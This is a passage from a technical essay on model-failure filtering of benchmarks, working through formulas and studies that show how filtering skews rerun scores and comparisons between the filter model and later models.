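That is close to a value from a real model. *Beyond the Mean* reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 37.0% on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, with about 78% of the variance lying between questions. In ten attempts at each question, it got 906 wrong every time and 524 right every time. If someone kept only the questions the model failed on one attempt, the formula predicts that it would score about 8% on a rerun. Qwen 2.5, a model of similar size, scored 44.9% with 89% of the variance between questions, which predicts a rerun score of about 5%. Both predictions are below the 10% that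 random guessing would earn on ten options, because these models tend to pick the same wrong option each time. Only a real rerun can confirm these predictions.

A smooth distribution of success rates is more realistic than three groups of items. The usual choice is the beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α / (α + β). When both parameters are below 1, most items have success rates near 0 or 1.

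An item with success probability p survives k attempts by M, all of them failures, with probability (1 − p)^k. The beta curve is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Multiplying it by (1 − p)^k adds k to the second exponent, which gives another beta curve with β + k in place of β. Its mean is the rerun score:

M's rerun score after k failures = α / (α + β + k).

For α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, M scores 60% on the pool, as in the example. Its rerun score is 0.3 / 1.5 = 20% after one failure and 0.3 / 4.5 = 6.7% after four. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the same distribution to predict how many problems a model solves in K tries. Its formula implies that a share B(α, β + K) / B(α, β) of the items survives, where B is the beta function. The table applies both formulas to a pool of 1,000 and compares the results with the three-group example.

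| Failures required | Three groups: items left | Three groups: rerun score | Beta(0.3, 0.2): items left | Beta(0.3, 0.2): rerun score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 12.5% | 400 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 350 | 7.1% | 320 | 12.0% |
| 4 | 313 | 2.0% | 257 | 6.7% |
| 8 | 301 | 0.1% | 208 | 3.5% |

The two pools have the same average and lose the same number of items after a single attempt, but their rerun scores soon diverge. The beta pool contains many items that M solves perhaps one time in ten, and these usually remain after four attempts. To calculate the rerun score, an auditor needs some information about the spread of solve rates as well as the pool score and the number of attempts.

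As a rule of thumb for that spread, Wang suggests a beta distribution with α = μ and β = 1 − μ, which fit the success rates on several test sets. Since α + β = 1, filtering on one failure halves the score, and filtering on k failures divides it by k + 1. A single model's rerun score is probably lower than this, because Wang combined the answers of several models with similar accuracy. Averaging over models gives a middling success rate to items that one model always gets right and another always gets wrong. Wang also found that better models' success rates are closer to 0 and 1, which lowers the rerun score as a share of the pool score.

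Builders sometimes choose not to filter as strictly as they could. Phan and colleagues kept the questions that models answered correctly on the finished Humanity's Last Exam "instead of strongly adversarially filtering". Removing those questions would have pushed the starting scores even closer to zero.

The general formula also covers looser filtering rules. Suppose the builders run M four times and keep an item if at least one attempt fails, so a = 1 − p^4. In the three-group pool, nearly all the coin-flip items now survive, the retained set has about 488 items, and M's rerun score is 19%. If the builders kept only items that M failed on all four attempts, its rerun score would be 2%.

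### Trades and concentrated gains

Suppose a later model, N, is exactly as good as M overall but solves a different mix of items. It always solves 60 of the 300 items that M never solves, and never solves 60 of the 500 that M always solves. On the coin-flip items it performs like M. Its score on the pool is (440 + 100 + 60) / 1,000, or 60%, the same as M's. On the retained set it gets 50 coin-flip items and the 60 new ones right, which is 110 out of 400, or 27.5%. This is 15 points higher than M's 12.5%, even though N is no better overall.

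The formula gives the same result. Both models get 440 reliable items right and, on average, 50 coin-flip items, so Cov(p, q) = 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13, and the excess gain is (0.19 − 0.13) / 0.4 = 0.15. For two equally able models, the numerator is the share of items M gets right twice minus the share M and N both get right. The excess therefore depends on how much more often M repeats its own successes than N matches them.

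Suppose instead that N really is better than M. It still solves all 500 items that M solves reliably, and it also solves 100 of the 300 that M never solved. Its pool score is 70%, a rise of 10 points. On the retained set it gets 150 out of 400, or 37.5%, a rise of 25 points. The excess gain is again 15 points, but here every new right answer reflects real improvement. The gain is larger on the retained set because the same 100 items are divided by 400 instead of 1,000.

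So excess gain can come from a trade of successes for failures, with the failures out of sight, or from a real gain that the filter concentrates in a smaller set. To separate the two causes, let R be the number of retained items and D the number discarded. N's total gain over the pool is its gain on the retained items minus its losses on the discarded ones. Rearranging gives

excess gain = (D / R) × (gain on the pool + average loss on the discarded items).

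In the example, D / R is 600 / 400 = 1.5. The equally able N gains nothing on the pool but loses 60 of the 600 discarded items, an average loss of 10 points, so the result is 1.5 × (0 + 10) = 15. The better N gains 10 points on the pool and loses nothing on the discarded items, which also gives 1.5 × (10 + 0) = 15. A light filter does little harm because it makes D / R small. If the builders had discarded only 100 of 1,000 items, the multiplier would be 100 / 900, or about 0.11.

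The table adds two more models that gain the same 100 items but lose some of M's.

| Model | Pool | Retained set | Discarded items | Excess gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, run again | 60% | 12.5% | 91.7% | – |
| N gains 60, loses 60 | 60% | 27.5% | 81.7% | 15 points |
| N gains 100, loses none | 70% | 37.5% | 91.7% | 15 points |
| N gains 100, loses 100 | 60% | 37.5% | 75.0% | 25 points |
| N gains 100, loses 200 | 50% | 37.5% | 58.3% | 35 points |

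The last three models score the same on the published test, although one is 10 points better than M, one is no better and one is 10 points worse. No analysis of the retained set alone can tell them apart, even over repeated runs, because all the losses are on items the builders removed.

M also has to retake the discarded items. It got every one of them right on the selection attempt, but it scores 91.7% on a rerun because about 100 of them are coin-flip items that it got right by luck. If N's score were compared with M's original 100%, N would appear to lose 8.3 points even though it is the better model.

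Running M more times before discarding items increases the excess gain from trades. If the builders keep only items that M fails four times in a row, about 313 remain and M scores 2% on a rerun. The equally able N still gains its 60 items and scores 21.2%, so the excess gain rises from 15 to 19.2 points. Repeated attempts remove most of the bad luck from the starting score, but they also shrink the test, so the same 60 items make up a larger share of it.

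Real model updates fix some failures and introduce others. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They also drew one attempt per question at random to simulate an ordinary single run. In that simulated run on IFBench, a set of 300 prompts that test whether a model follows exact instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32 prompts that GPT-5.4 had failed and failed 31 that GPT-5.4 had passed. Averaged over all 50 attempts, Sol scored 2 points lower than GPT-5.4.

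At GPT-5.4's average of 62.8%, a single run would miss about 112 of the 300 prompts. If someone had built a test from those misses, Sol would have scored about 32 out of 112, or 29%, and the test would have left out Sol's 31 new failures. Part of that 29% is luck, because GPT-5.4 would also have solved some of these prompts on a second try. Across all nine of Xu and Wu's comparisons, single runs showed 221 changes from wrong to right, and 120 of these were on questions where the newer model had reliably improved, by at least 20 percentage points over 50 attempts. So luck may account for a large minority of such changes, but probably not most.

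These rates of change are likely higher than usual because Xu and Wu chose test sets on which the models were often inconsistent. They left out GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro because too few of their questions qualified. The kind of failure also matters. When Sol replaced GPT-5.5, the IFBench score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but hardly fell when the scoring tolerated small differences in format.

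*Beyond the Mean* reports that Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 on the 2,000 questions, a net gain of about 32 questions. Among questions that Llama 3 had solved in at most two of ten attempts, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Among those it had solved at least eight times, 105 got worse and none improved. (Both counts leave out questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong.) A filter that kept only the questions Llama 3 failed in a single attempt would keep most of the 163 and discard most of the 105.

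Wang's measurements on MATH500 suggest that the excess gain for closely matched models is typically below about μ / 8, or 7.5 points for a filter model that scores 60%. If M and N have the same average and the same variance, Var(p) − Cov(p, q) is half the variance of q − p, the difference between their success rates on each item. Wang measured this variance for many pairs of models. On MATH500, the standard error it caused was typically less than half of that from attempt noise, so the variance was less than a quarter of the attempt-noise variance. Wang approximates the attempt-noise variance between two such models as μ(1 − μ), which gives the limit of about μ / 8. By this standard, the trade of 60 items in the invented pool is rather large. Successive checkpoints from one training run differ even less, so their excess gain should be small.

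### When the filter leaves the comparison alone

The excess gain is zero whenever Cov(p, q) = Var(p), meaning that the improvement from M to N on an item is uncorrelated with how well M did on it. The simplest case is a uniform improvement, q = p + δ, with the same δ for every item. Adding a constant doesn't change a covariance, so Cov(p, q) = Var(p).

The invented pool can't show this, because M already solves half of its items every time and can't improve on them. In a different pool, M solves 400 items 80% of the time, 300 items 50% of the time and 300 items 20% of the time, for a score of 53%. Removing the items M solves in one attempt leaves about 470, and M scores 39.8% when rerun on those. If N is 10 points more likely to solve every item, it scores 63% on the pool and 49.8% on the retained set. The filter lowers both models' scores by about 13 points, so the gain is 10 points on either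 set.

A uniform improvement is possible only if M's success rate is not already near 100% on any question, and *Beyond the Mean* found that Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 were consistently right or consistently wrong on most questions. Exact equality will therefore be rare with a strong filter model. It is more plausible with a weak model and a hard question pool, because few success rates will be near 100%.

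The filter also causes no distortion when M has the same chance of answering every item correctly. Var(p) and Cov(p, q) are then both zero, and keeping the items M fails amounts to drawing a random sample.

Comparisons between two later models come out well more often. If neither N1 nor N2 served as the filter, M's variance drops out of the calculation, and the excess in the gap between them depends only on whether one shares more successes with M than the other does:

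excess gain from N1 to N2 = (Cov(p, q1) − Cov(p, q2)) / (1 − μ).

In the invented pool, the N that trades 60 items scores 27.5% on the retained set and the N that gains 100 scores 37.5%. Their ranking and the 10-point gap between them are the same as on the full pool, because both covariances with M are 0.13. However, each model's gain over M is 15 points too large. A reader who leaves out the filter model and compares only later models may therefore get an accurate comparison from the same published numbers.

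Excess gain can also be negative. Suppose M solves 500 items 80% of the time and never solves the other 500, while N always solves the first 500 and none of the rest. On the full pool, the score rises from 40% to 50%. Filtering with one attempt by M leaves about 100 of the easier items and all 500 hard ones, and on these the score rises from 13.3% to 16.7%. The measured gain is only a third of the gain on the pool because N improved on items M could usually solve, and filtering removed most of those. Whether excess gain is positive or negative can change as models improve, which affects the S-shaped curve that scores often follow over time.

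### Questions written by trial and error

All of this assumes a fixed pool of candidate questions, each of which the filter keeps or discards. Model-in-the-loop writing may have no such pool, because it isn't obvious whether a writer's discarded drafts are separate candidates or earlier versions of the same question.

Suppose writers have 100 ideas for questions. For 50 of them, M has an 80% chance of solving any draft, and it never solves the other 50. If each idea gets a single draft, M scores 40% on the pool. The filter keeps the questions M failed, which are about 10 of the easier ones and all 50 hard ones. When M is rerun on these 60 questions, it solves about 8, or 13%.

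If writers may instead redraft until M fails, every idea eventually passes the filter. An easier idea takes five drafts on average, but its final draft is no harder than the others, and M still solves it 80% of the time. The retained set has 100 questions, and M scores 40% when rerun on it. For the same process and published test, the filter's measured effect depends on which drafts count as the pool. If the pool is the writers' first drafts, on which M also scores 40%, the filter has not lowered the score. If it is all of the roughly 300 drafts, on which M scores 67%, the filter has lowered the score by 27 points.

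With a limit of five drafts, as in the first round of Adversarial NLI, about two thirds of the easier ideas would get through and the rerun score would be 32%. Real writers also learn from the model's answers and make later drafts harder, which would lower the score further. A rerun on the finished test measures the combined result without defining a pool. The excess gain, however, is a difference between the finished test and another set of items, so its value depends on which other set is chosen.

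The choice of filter model also changes what people write. *Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform for writing items against live models, reports that in an earlier reading-comprehension project called "Beat the AI," valid items took longer to write when the model was stronger, and people scored lower on those items. The writers had evidently switched to different questions. A strong and a weak filter model would therefore produce different candidate pools as well as different retained sets, even with the same writers and instructions.

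Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could also revise their questions and retry, so the best available substitute for the pool is probably a sample of first drafts with checked answers, if the organisers kept those drafts.

### ImageNet-v2, a measured case

Engstrom and colleagues made the clearest measurement of bias from noisy selection in their study of ImageNet-v2, a replica of ImageNet. Their correction reduced the drop in accuracy between the original and the replica from 11.7 points to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The replica's builders selected images by how often crowdworkers accepted them, not by whether models failed on them.

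The bias has the same cause as M's rerun score. ImageNet's images had already passed a quality check, while the candidates for the replica came from a larger, lower-quality collection on the photo site Flickr. If ten workers look at a picture from each source and the two get the same acceptance rate, the Flickr picture's true rate is probably lower. Most Flickr candidates have lower true rates, so chance is more likely to have raised its observed rate.

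Engstrom and colleagues show the size of the effect in a simplified model where acceptance rates follow Beta(α, β) on Flickr and Beta(α + 1, β) in ImageNet. Matching images by n workers' votes then gives a mixture in which a share n / (n + α + β) looks like ImageNet and the rest looks like unfiltered Flickr. With α = β = 2, 29% of the replica would be no better than the raw candidates if ten workers voted, and 9% if 40 did. The number of workers n appears in this formula where the number of failures k appears in the formula for the rerun score.

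They also tested the explanation on the votes that the replica's builders had collected. Matching with five workers per image instead of ten increased the drop in accuracy from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was the cause. When they used five workers' votes for matching and set the others aside, the votes used for matching overstated the true acceptance rate by 2 to 3 points.

They corrected the drop by using votes from 40 new workers per image to reweight the replica so that its acceptance rates matched ImageNet's. This cut the drop to 5.7 points. But 40 votes are noisy, so the reweighting repeated a little of the original mistake. A standard correction called the jackknife, which estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time, brought the drop to 4.6 points. Fitting curves to the true acceptance rates gave the final estimate of 3.6 points. The estimate therefore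 depends on the method, although each step that accounted for more of the noise lowered it.

The correction changed the measured gains as well as the accuracy level. Before the correction, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet went with 1.13 extra points on the replica, so newer models seemed to be improving faster on the replica. Afterward, the figure was 1.01 ± 0.09, which is consistent with equal progress on both. Noisy selection had apparently made gains on the replica look about a tenth larger than they were.

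Selection noise may not be the only explanation for the drop. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of it to images that contain several objects, where the official label is only one of several right answers. These images are more common in the replica. They can still have high acceptance rates, as *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out, so matching on acceptance wouldn't necessarily remove them. The two explanations may also overlap, so adding their estimates together could count part of the drop twice.

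ImageNet-v2 is good evidence that noisy selection can move a score by several points and alter an apparent rate of progress. But it can't be used to estimate the size of these effects in tests filtered by model failures, where the noise comes from a model's own attempts. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect of selecting on model scores. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a fixed set of questions. Selecting high scores in this loop made the final scores too high, whereas a filter that keeps failures makes scores too low. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on questions the loop had never used. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

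## Testing whether the filter lowered one model's score or every model's

The formulas for excess gain require results from running models on the candidate pool, which builders rarely publish. An auditor who has only the finished test can still use it to compare a filter model with a model that wasn't used in the selection but does equally well on an unfiltered test of similar skills. If the filter model scores lower, the filtering selected questions that exploit weaknesses particular to that model. If both models score far below their usual level, the retained questions are hard for models generally, or some of the questions are faulty.

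When two models are equally able, the difference between their scores on the retained set equals the excess gain. In the invented pool, M and the version of N that trades 60 items are equally able. The filter lowers both scores by 32.5 points and lowers M's by another 15.

The filter model's score has to come from a rerun. The model it is compared with should come from a different training lineage, since a close relative may share the filter model's weaknesses and hide the gap. The two should also score almost the same on the unfiltered test. If one leads by 5 points there, its lead on harder questions would be unknown even without a filter. At least one of the two needs to score clearly above chance, because all models look alike near chance.

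Researchers who control the filter can avoid the matching problem by keeping the models fixed and changing the filter. They can then see whether a model does unusually badly on the set it was used to filter.

### Eighteen models, each used as a filter

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the largest controlled experiment of this kind in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 language models in turn as the filter model, then scored all 18 on every filtered set. The models ranged from small versions of RoBERTa with about 45 million parameters to a DeBERTa model with 1.5 billion. The experiment covered four datasets: SNLI and MNLI, which test natural language inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which test commonsense reasoning with multiple-choice questions.

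Phang and colleagues used AFLite as the filter, modified so that only the evaluation data differed from one filter model to the next. They fine-tuned each filter model (trained it further on the task) with a small part of the training data. In each cycle, 64 simple classifiers learned only from training items, and the researchers removed every evaluation item that at least 75% of the classifiers got right, with no limit on how many items they could remove per cycle. Separately, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of each of the 18 models on the full training set and scored it on the remaining evaluation items.

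The results are averages over three fine-tuning runs and three filtering runs. A fresh copy of the model took the test, not the copy used as the filter, so a model's score on its own filtered set measures how far the filter's effect carries over to another model with the same pretraining (the initial training on general text).

Most filter models removed more than half of the evaluation items in the first cycle, and stronger ones generally removed more.

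Filtering with stronger models also lowered the scores of nearly all the models. On the full MNLI set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the large DeBERTa v3, the strongest of the 18, none scored above 45% (chance is about 33%). The drops were smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance. Phang and colleagues suggest that these datasets were harder to begin with, so the simple classifiers could pick out fewer easy items.

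The weakest models were a partial exception, doing slightly better on three of the datasets as the filter model got stronger. Phang and colleagues offer two explanations. Weak models may get some items right that strong models miss, and a strong filter model leaves those items in. Weak models may also rely on simple rules of thumb. A weak filter model would then keep the items that break those rules, while a strong one would get them right and remove them.

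The drop shared by the models was therefore large, but their ranking changed with the filter model, even excluding cases where a model was tested on questions it had filtered itself. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest filters scrambled the ranking. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

Some of the change in ranking is probably noise. With the strongest filters, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI, so a few items could move a model several places. Scores were also close before filtering, with 11 of the 18 models between 91.0% and 93.1% on the full SNLI set. When models score this close together, changes in their ranking are weak evidence that a filter is unfair to any of them.

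Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank on the set that its own pretrained version had filtered. All but the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, usually dropped several places, and no model rose on any dataset. Noise is a poor explanation, because random changes would have moved some of the mid-ranked models up. Ranks don't measure how many points the models lost, and with scores this close, several places may be only a point or two, but the direction is clear. The drop also appeared in copies trained separately from the filter model, so an auditor should treat close relatives of a filter model as filter models too.

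Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more items on which human annotators had disagreed, so a drop in every model's score doesn't prove that the questions are sound and difficult.

### Questions written to fool a particular model

The same researchers tested two datasets that people had written to fool a live model. For Adversarial NLI, they fine-tuned their 18 models on SNLI and MNLI only. Crowdworkers had written the first round to fool BERT-Large. About half of the models scored at chance on it, and the stronger ones scored well above chance. On the second and third rounds, written to fool RoBERTa-Large, most models scored near chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large itself scored well below chance.

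Random guessing would get about a third of the answers right, so difficulty alone can't explain a score below that. RoBERTa-Large must have favored wrong answers. The crowdworkers had tried to fool different copies of the model, which had also trained on Adversarial NLI's earlier rounds, so they had evidently found mistakes that RoBERTa-Large tends to make with or without that extra training. RoBERTa-Large was also among the stronger models on ordinary data, with 89.6% on MNLI, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain why it fell behind weaker ones.

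In the other dataset, AdversarialQA, models answer questions about a passage by picking out words from it. Writers produced a separate set of questions to fool each of three models: BiDAF (an older reading model), BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. Phang and colleagues trained their models on SQuAD, an ordinary dataset in the same format. Nearly all of these models gave exactly the right words for more than 10% of the AdversarialQA questions and scored above 20 on F1, a measure out of 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping words. All models scored lower on the sets written to fool stronger models, though stronger models still tended to do better. The sets seemed only slightly harder for the models they targeted.

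Only two of the targeted models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among the 18, and both are weaker than the models whose filtering had changed the rankings most. Phang and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusion about this way of collecting questions. For both methods, they recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a filtered set's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it.

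### Changing the filter on HellaSwag and SNLI

HellaSwag might seem to contradict these findings. Zellers and colleagues used BERT-Large to select the test's wrong endings, yet it still scored highest of the models on the finished test, with 47.3%. OpenAI's GPT scored 41.7%, the smaller BERT-Base 40.5%, and people 95.6%. ESIM+ELMo, the best model on SWAG before BERT, scored 59% on SWAG but 33.3% on HellaSwag. Zellers and colleagues concluded that making the test adversarial to BERT had also made it adversarial to every other model.

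BERT-Large could still have ranked first on HellaSwag if the filter had penalized it, because it was already far ahead on SWAG. Its lead over ESIM+ELMo shrank from about 28 points on SWAG to 14 on HellaSwag, partly because ESIM+ELMo's score had little room to fall before reaching the 25% expected from guessing. GPT is also an imperfect comparison, since it generated the incorrect endings.

Zellers and colleagues also rebuilt the WikiHow part of the test with five different filters, leaving out the human check, and scored BERT-Large on each version. The simple classifiers behind SWAG barely lowered its score. BERT-Large scored 63% when BERT-Base was the filter and about 41% when BERT-Large itself was the filter. This difference of about 22 points combines an effect specific to BERT-Large with one that would lower any model's score, because BERT-Large has three times as many parameters as BERT-Base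 and is a stronger filter. Separating these effects would require BERT-Base's score on both versions. If BERT-Base lost much less than BERT-Large when the filter changed, most of the 22 points would be specific to BERT-Large.

Le Bras and colleagues published enough scores for SNLI to make that comparison. They filtered the dataset with ESIM (a model that predates BERT), BERT, and RoBERTa. They used a stricter threshold than in their main filtered version, and filtering with RoBERTa left only 92,000 training items.

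| Model tested | Full SNLI | ESIM as filter | BERT as filter | RoBERTa as filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

When the filter changed from ESIM to BERT, BERT lost 12.9 points, RoBERTa 7.5 and ESIM+ELMo 7.3. When it changed from BERT to RoBERTa, RoBERTa lost 8.8 points, BERT 4.8 and ESIM+ELMo 2.3. Both times, the model that had just become the filter lost the most, by a margin of 4 or 5 points. But most of the loss was shared, since every model had lost at least 30 points in total with RoBERTa as the filter.

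These differences are approximate because the models also trained on the filtered data, and each filter left a different amount of it. Training on a random 92,000 items lowered RoBERTa's score by 4.3 points and BERT's by 3.7, which is a small part of the total drop and about the same for both models.

Comparing models on one filtered set would have missed the extra penalty to the model used as the filter. With RoBERTa as the filter, RoBERTa's score fell 30.0 points from the full set to the filtered set, while BERT's fell 34.3. On MultiNLI (also called MNLI), RoBERTa's score fell 24 points and BERT's fell 31. An auditor might conclude from these drops that the filter did no special harm to RoBERTa, but RoBERTa lost less because it was the stronger model and better at hard questions.

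People lost 10.3 points on the set that was filtered with RoBERTa, about a third of what the models lost. Le Bras and colleagues take this to mean that the items left after filtering are somewhat harder for people too, and that AFLite may remove some items that really were easy. The human scores come from the original annotators' labels. Difficult items and badly labelled ones would both lower agreement, so these scores can't be used to tell them apart.

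### Photographs that fool other networks too

Image tests give clearer evidence that filtering leaves items that are hard for other models too. Le Bras and colleagues used EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, to filter ImageNet down to 40% of its images. B7's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5%. The ResNets, which have a different design, fell further. ResNet-152 lost 27.3 points, falling from 80.6% to 53.3%, while EfficientNet-B3, a smaller relative of the filter with a similar starting score, lost 24.4.

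That difference seems to come from training on less data. When Le Bras and colleagues trained the models on a random 40% of ImageNet and tested them on the ordinary validation set, ResNet-152 scored 71.0% and EfficientNet-B3 scored 75.1%. Their filtered scores were 17.7 and 17.8 points lower, respectively, so being related to the filter apparently made no difference to B3. This is a rough calculation from published averages, but it shows no sign of the penalty that Phang and colleagues found for language models.

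Hendrycks and colleagues tested their ImageNet-A photographs on networks that had not helped to choose them. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on normal images of the same 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, the two ResNet-50s used as the filter scored zero, a new ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 2.17%, and DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored about 2%. So chance differences between one trained ResNet-50 and another explain only about 2 points of the drop, and a different but comparable design scored no higher than the new ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%, based on their graduate students.

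Later designs did better. Res2Net-50, a modified ResNet, scored 14.6%. DeiT, a vision Transformer without the convolutions used in the other networks, scored 19.0% in its small version and 28.2% in its base version. The newer networks may be better at difficult photographs, or they may differ enough from ResNet-50 to avoid some of its mistakes. Part of DeiT's advantage may also come from Mixup, a training technique that raised a ResNet-50's score by about 4 points. Distinguishing greater ability from different mistakes would require a set of photographs filtered using a Transformer. If ResNet-50 did much better on that set than on ImageNet-A, much of the original drop was specific to its kind of network.

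Hendrycks and colleagues point out that language questions filtered against one model often transfer poorly to others, even weaker ones. They cite a case where the questions BERT got wrong did not reliably fool the first GPT. A result from image classifiers is therefore a poor guide to what a filter does in a language test.

### The same test on current models

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gives a recent example with commercial models. Ovcharov started with 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine published for candidates for appellate judgeships, and wanted to remove those that a model could answer from the options alone. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the options for each question eight times, in random order and without the question itself, and dropped the question if the model chose the right answer five or more times. This left 8,128 questions.

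On these items, Haiku scored 20.4% with the question hidden, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, still scored 51.5%, so the set wasn't clean, even though Haiku's score made it look that way.

The filter also seems to have worked against most other models. Of 18 models outside the filter, 14 stayed within about 3 points of chance after Ovcharov corrected for their preferences for certain answer positions. The exceptions were GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which comes from the same company as Haiku. On a sample of the discarded items, 11 of 12 models scored between 52% and 79% without the question, so most models could guess what Haiku could guess. The filter seems to have worked against models up to roughly Haiku's strength and failed against several stronger ones. Comparing only models of equal strength would have missed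 this, which is a reason to include at least one much stronger model.

Correcting for answer position matters whenever scores are near chance. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A for 92% of the items, and because A was correct more than a quarter of the time, it scored 29% without understanding anything. Ovcharov placed the right answer in each of the four positions in turn, so that a model that always picks A scores exactly 25% and anything higher reflects the content of the options.

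*JMedEthicBench (2026)*, a test of medical safety for Japanese language models, checks whether filtering had raised the scores of the five model families used in the filtering. It compares 15 models from those families with three from outside, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. It compares the two groups on each of 2,345 questions, which is more informative than comparing two averages. But with only three outside models, a difference between the groups could instead reflect how their developers train for safety.

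*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) studies panels in which several models attempt each question and builders keep the questions that few of them solve. Suppose a panel has four models and keeps a question if fewer than two solve it. Model A's result affects whether a question is kept only when exactly one of the other three has solved it. The question then stays if A fails and is removed if A succeeds. A's result can therefore only add failures to its own record or remove successes from it.

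Li measures the penalty by scoring a model on two sets of questions, one filtered with its vote and the other with an outside model's vote instead. Because the same model takes both tests, Li doesn't need to find an equally able model for comparison. Li proves that the model can't score higher on the set it helped choose if the scored answers are the same ones that counted as votes. If the model is rerun, its answers may change and the guarantee no longer holds.

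On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the penalty also appeared when panel members answered in a prompt format not used in the voting, so it wasn't only bad luck on particular attempts. When half of the panel came from one line of models, other models from that line scored slightly lower than they did with a more varied panel. This agrees with Phang and colleagues' finding about shared pretraining, though Li calls the disadvantage modest.

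Li also looked at the original MMLU questions that remained in MMLU-Pro after its builders filtered them with a panel of models and then reviewed them. The ranking of models changed more on these questions than on comparison sets of similar subject and difficulty. The extra changes were mostly among models scoring near chance and among descendants of Llama 2, the line that had half of the panel's votes. Li did not establish that any filter model switched places with an unrelated system. This filter may have had little effect on the ranking of leading models that scored well above chance.

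### The launch scores of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam also filtered its questions with a panel, under a much stricter rule. Phan and colleagues published scores for four of the filter models and four others. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini can't read images, so the fair comparison uses the text-only questions.

| Model | In the filter? | Full exam | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 2.3% |
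| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | – | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | No | – | 13.4% |

On text, the filter models average 4.8% and the outside models 7.9%. This 3-point difference doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the groups also differ in how many reasoning models they include. Three of the four outside models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, while o1 is the only one among the four filter models.

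The most closely matched pair is o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had presented as comparable to o1 in mathematics and coding. R1 leads by 0.7 points. The exam has about 2,150 text-only questions, so this difference has a margin of error of roughly 1.6 points either way from the choice of questions. Grok 2 leads GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from the same year, by 0.9 points, with a margin of about 1 point. Both gaps are in the direction we would expect if the filter lowered the scores of the models used in it more than those of other models, but neither is clearly different from zero.

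The newest model in the table, o3-mini, is 5.6 points ahead of o1. This looks more like the result of particular strength in mathematics than of a general penalty on o1 for having served as a filter. o3-mini scored 18.6% to o1's 7.4% in mathematics and 15.3% to 6.9% in physics, but o1 led in the humanities, 8.8% to 5.2%, and the two tied in computer science. If filtering explained the gap, o3-mini would be expected to lead in most subjects, because the same rule applied to all of them. The smaller subjects are noisy, though, and the engineering percentages fit a group of only 62 questions.

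Grok 2 and R1 were not used to select the exam's questions, but they scored almost as low as their nearest counterparts that were. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the low launch scores were not limited to the models used for filtering. In percentage points, most of the difficulty was common to the models of the time.

The comparison can't establish how low the scores would have been without a filter. If the panel's members and the outside models make similar mistakes, filtering lowers both groups' scores and leaves no gap between them. The comparison also can't separate difficult questions from wrong answer keys, which lower every model's score in the same way. It gives little evidence about excess gain for much stronger models, because that depends on how their successes overlap with the panel's, which can't be inferred from R1's overlap with o1.

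The data also have weaknesses. The table leaves out o1-mini and o1-preview, which helped to filter the text questions. The versions of GPT-4o and o1 that took the finished exam were dated 20 November and 17 December 2024 respectively, so their scores are true rerun scores only if the same versions did the filtering. Phan and colleagues ran most of the models at a setting that reduces random variation in their answers, but o1 doesn't allow that setting, so its score depends more on chance.

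Results for each question would allow a better test, because an auditor could check whether outside models and filter models get the same questions right. Stanford's AIMS lab hosts a table of such results for Phan and colleagues' exam. It covers 1,792 questions and 19 later systems, but none of the original filter models, and 39% of its cells are filled. An auditor would first have to run the versions of the filter models that were used for filtering, along with Grok 2, R1 and other outside models from the same period, on the same questions.

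## Checking whether the filter kept faulty questions

When a question's official answer is wrong, models from every family tend to fail it, so comparing the filter models with outside models won't reveal the error. Filtering also increases the share of such questions in the test set. When a capable model gives the right answer, the grader marks it wrong because it doesn't match the official one, and the builders keep the question because it looks hard.

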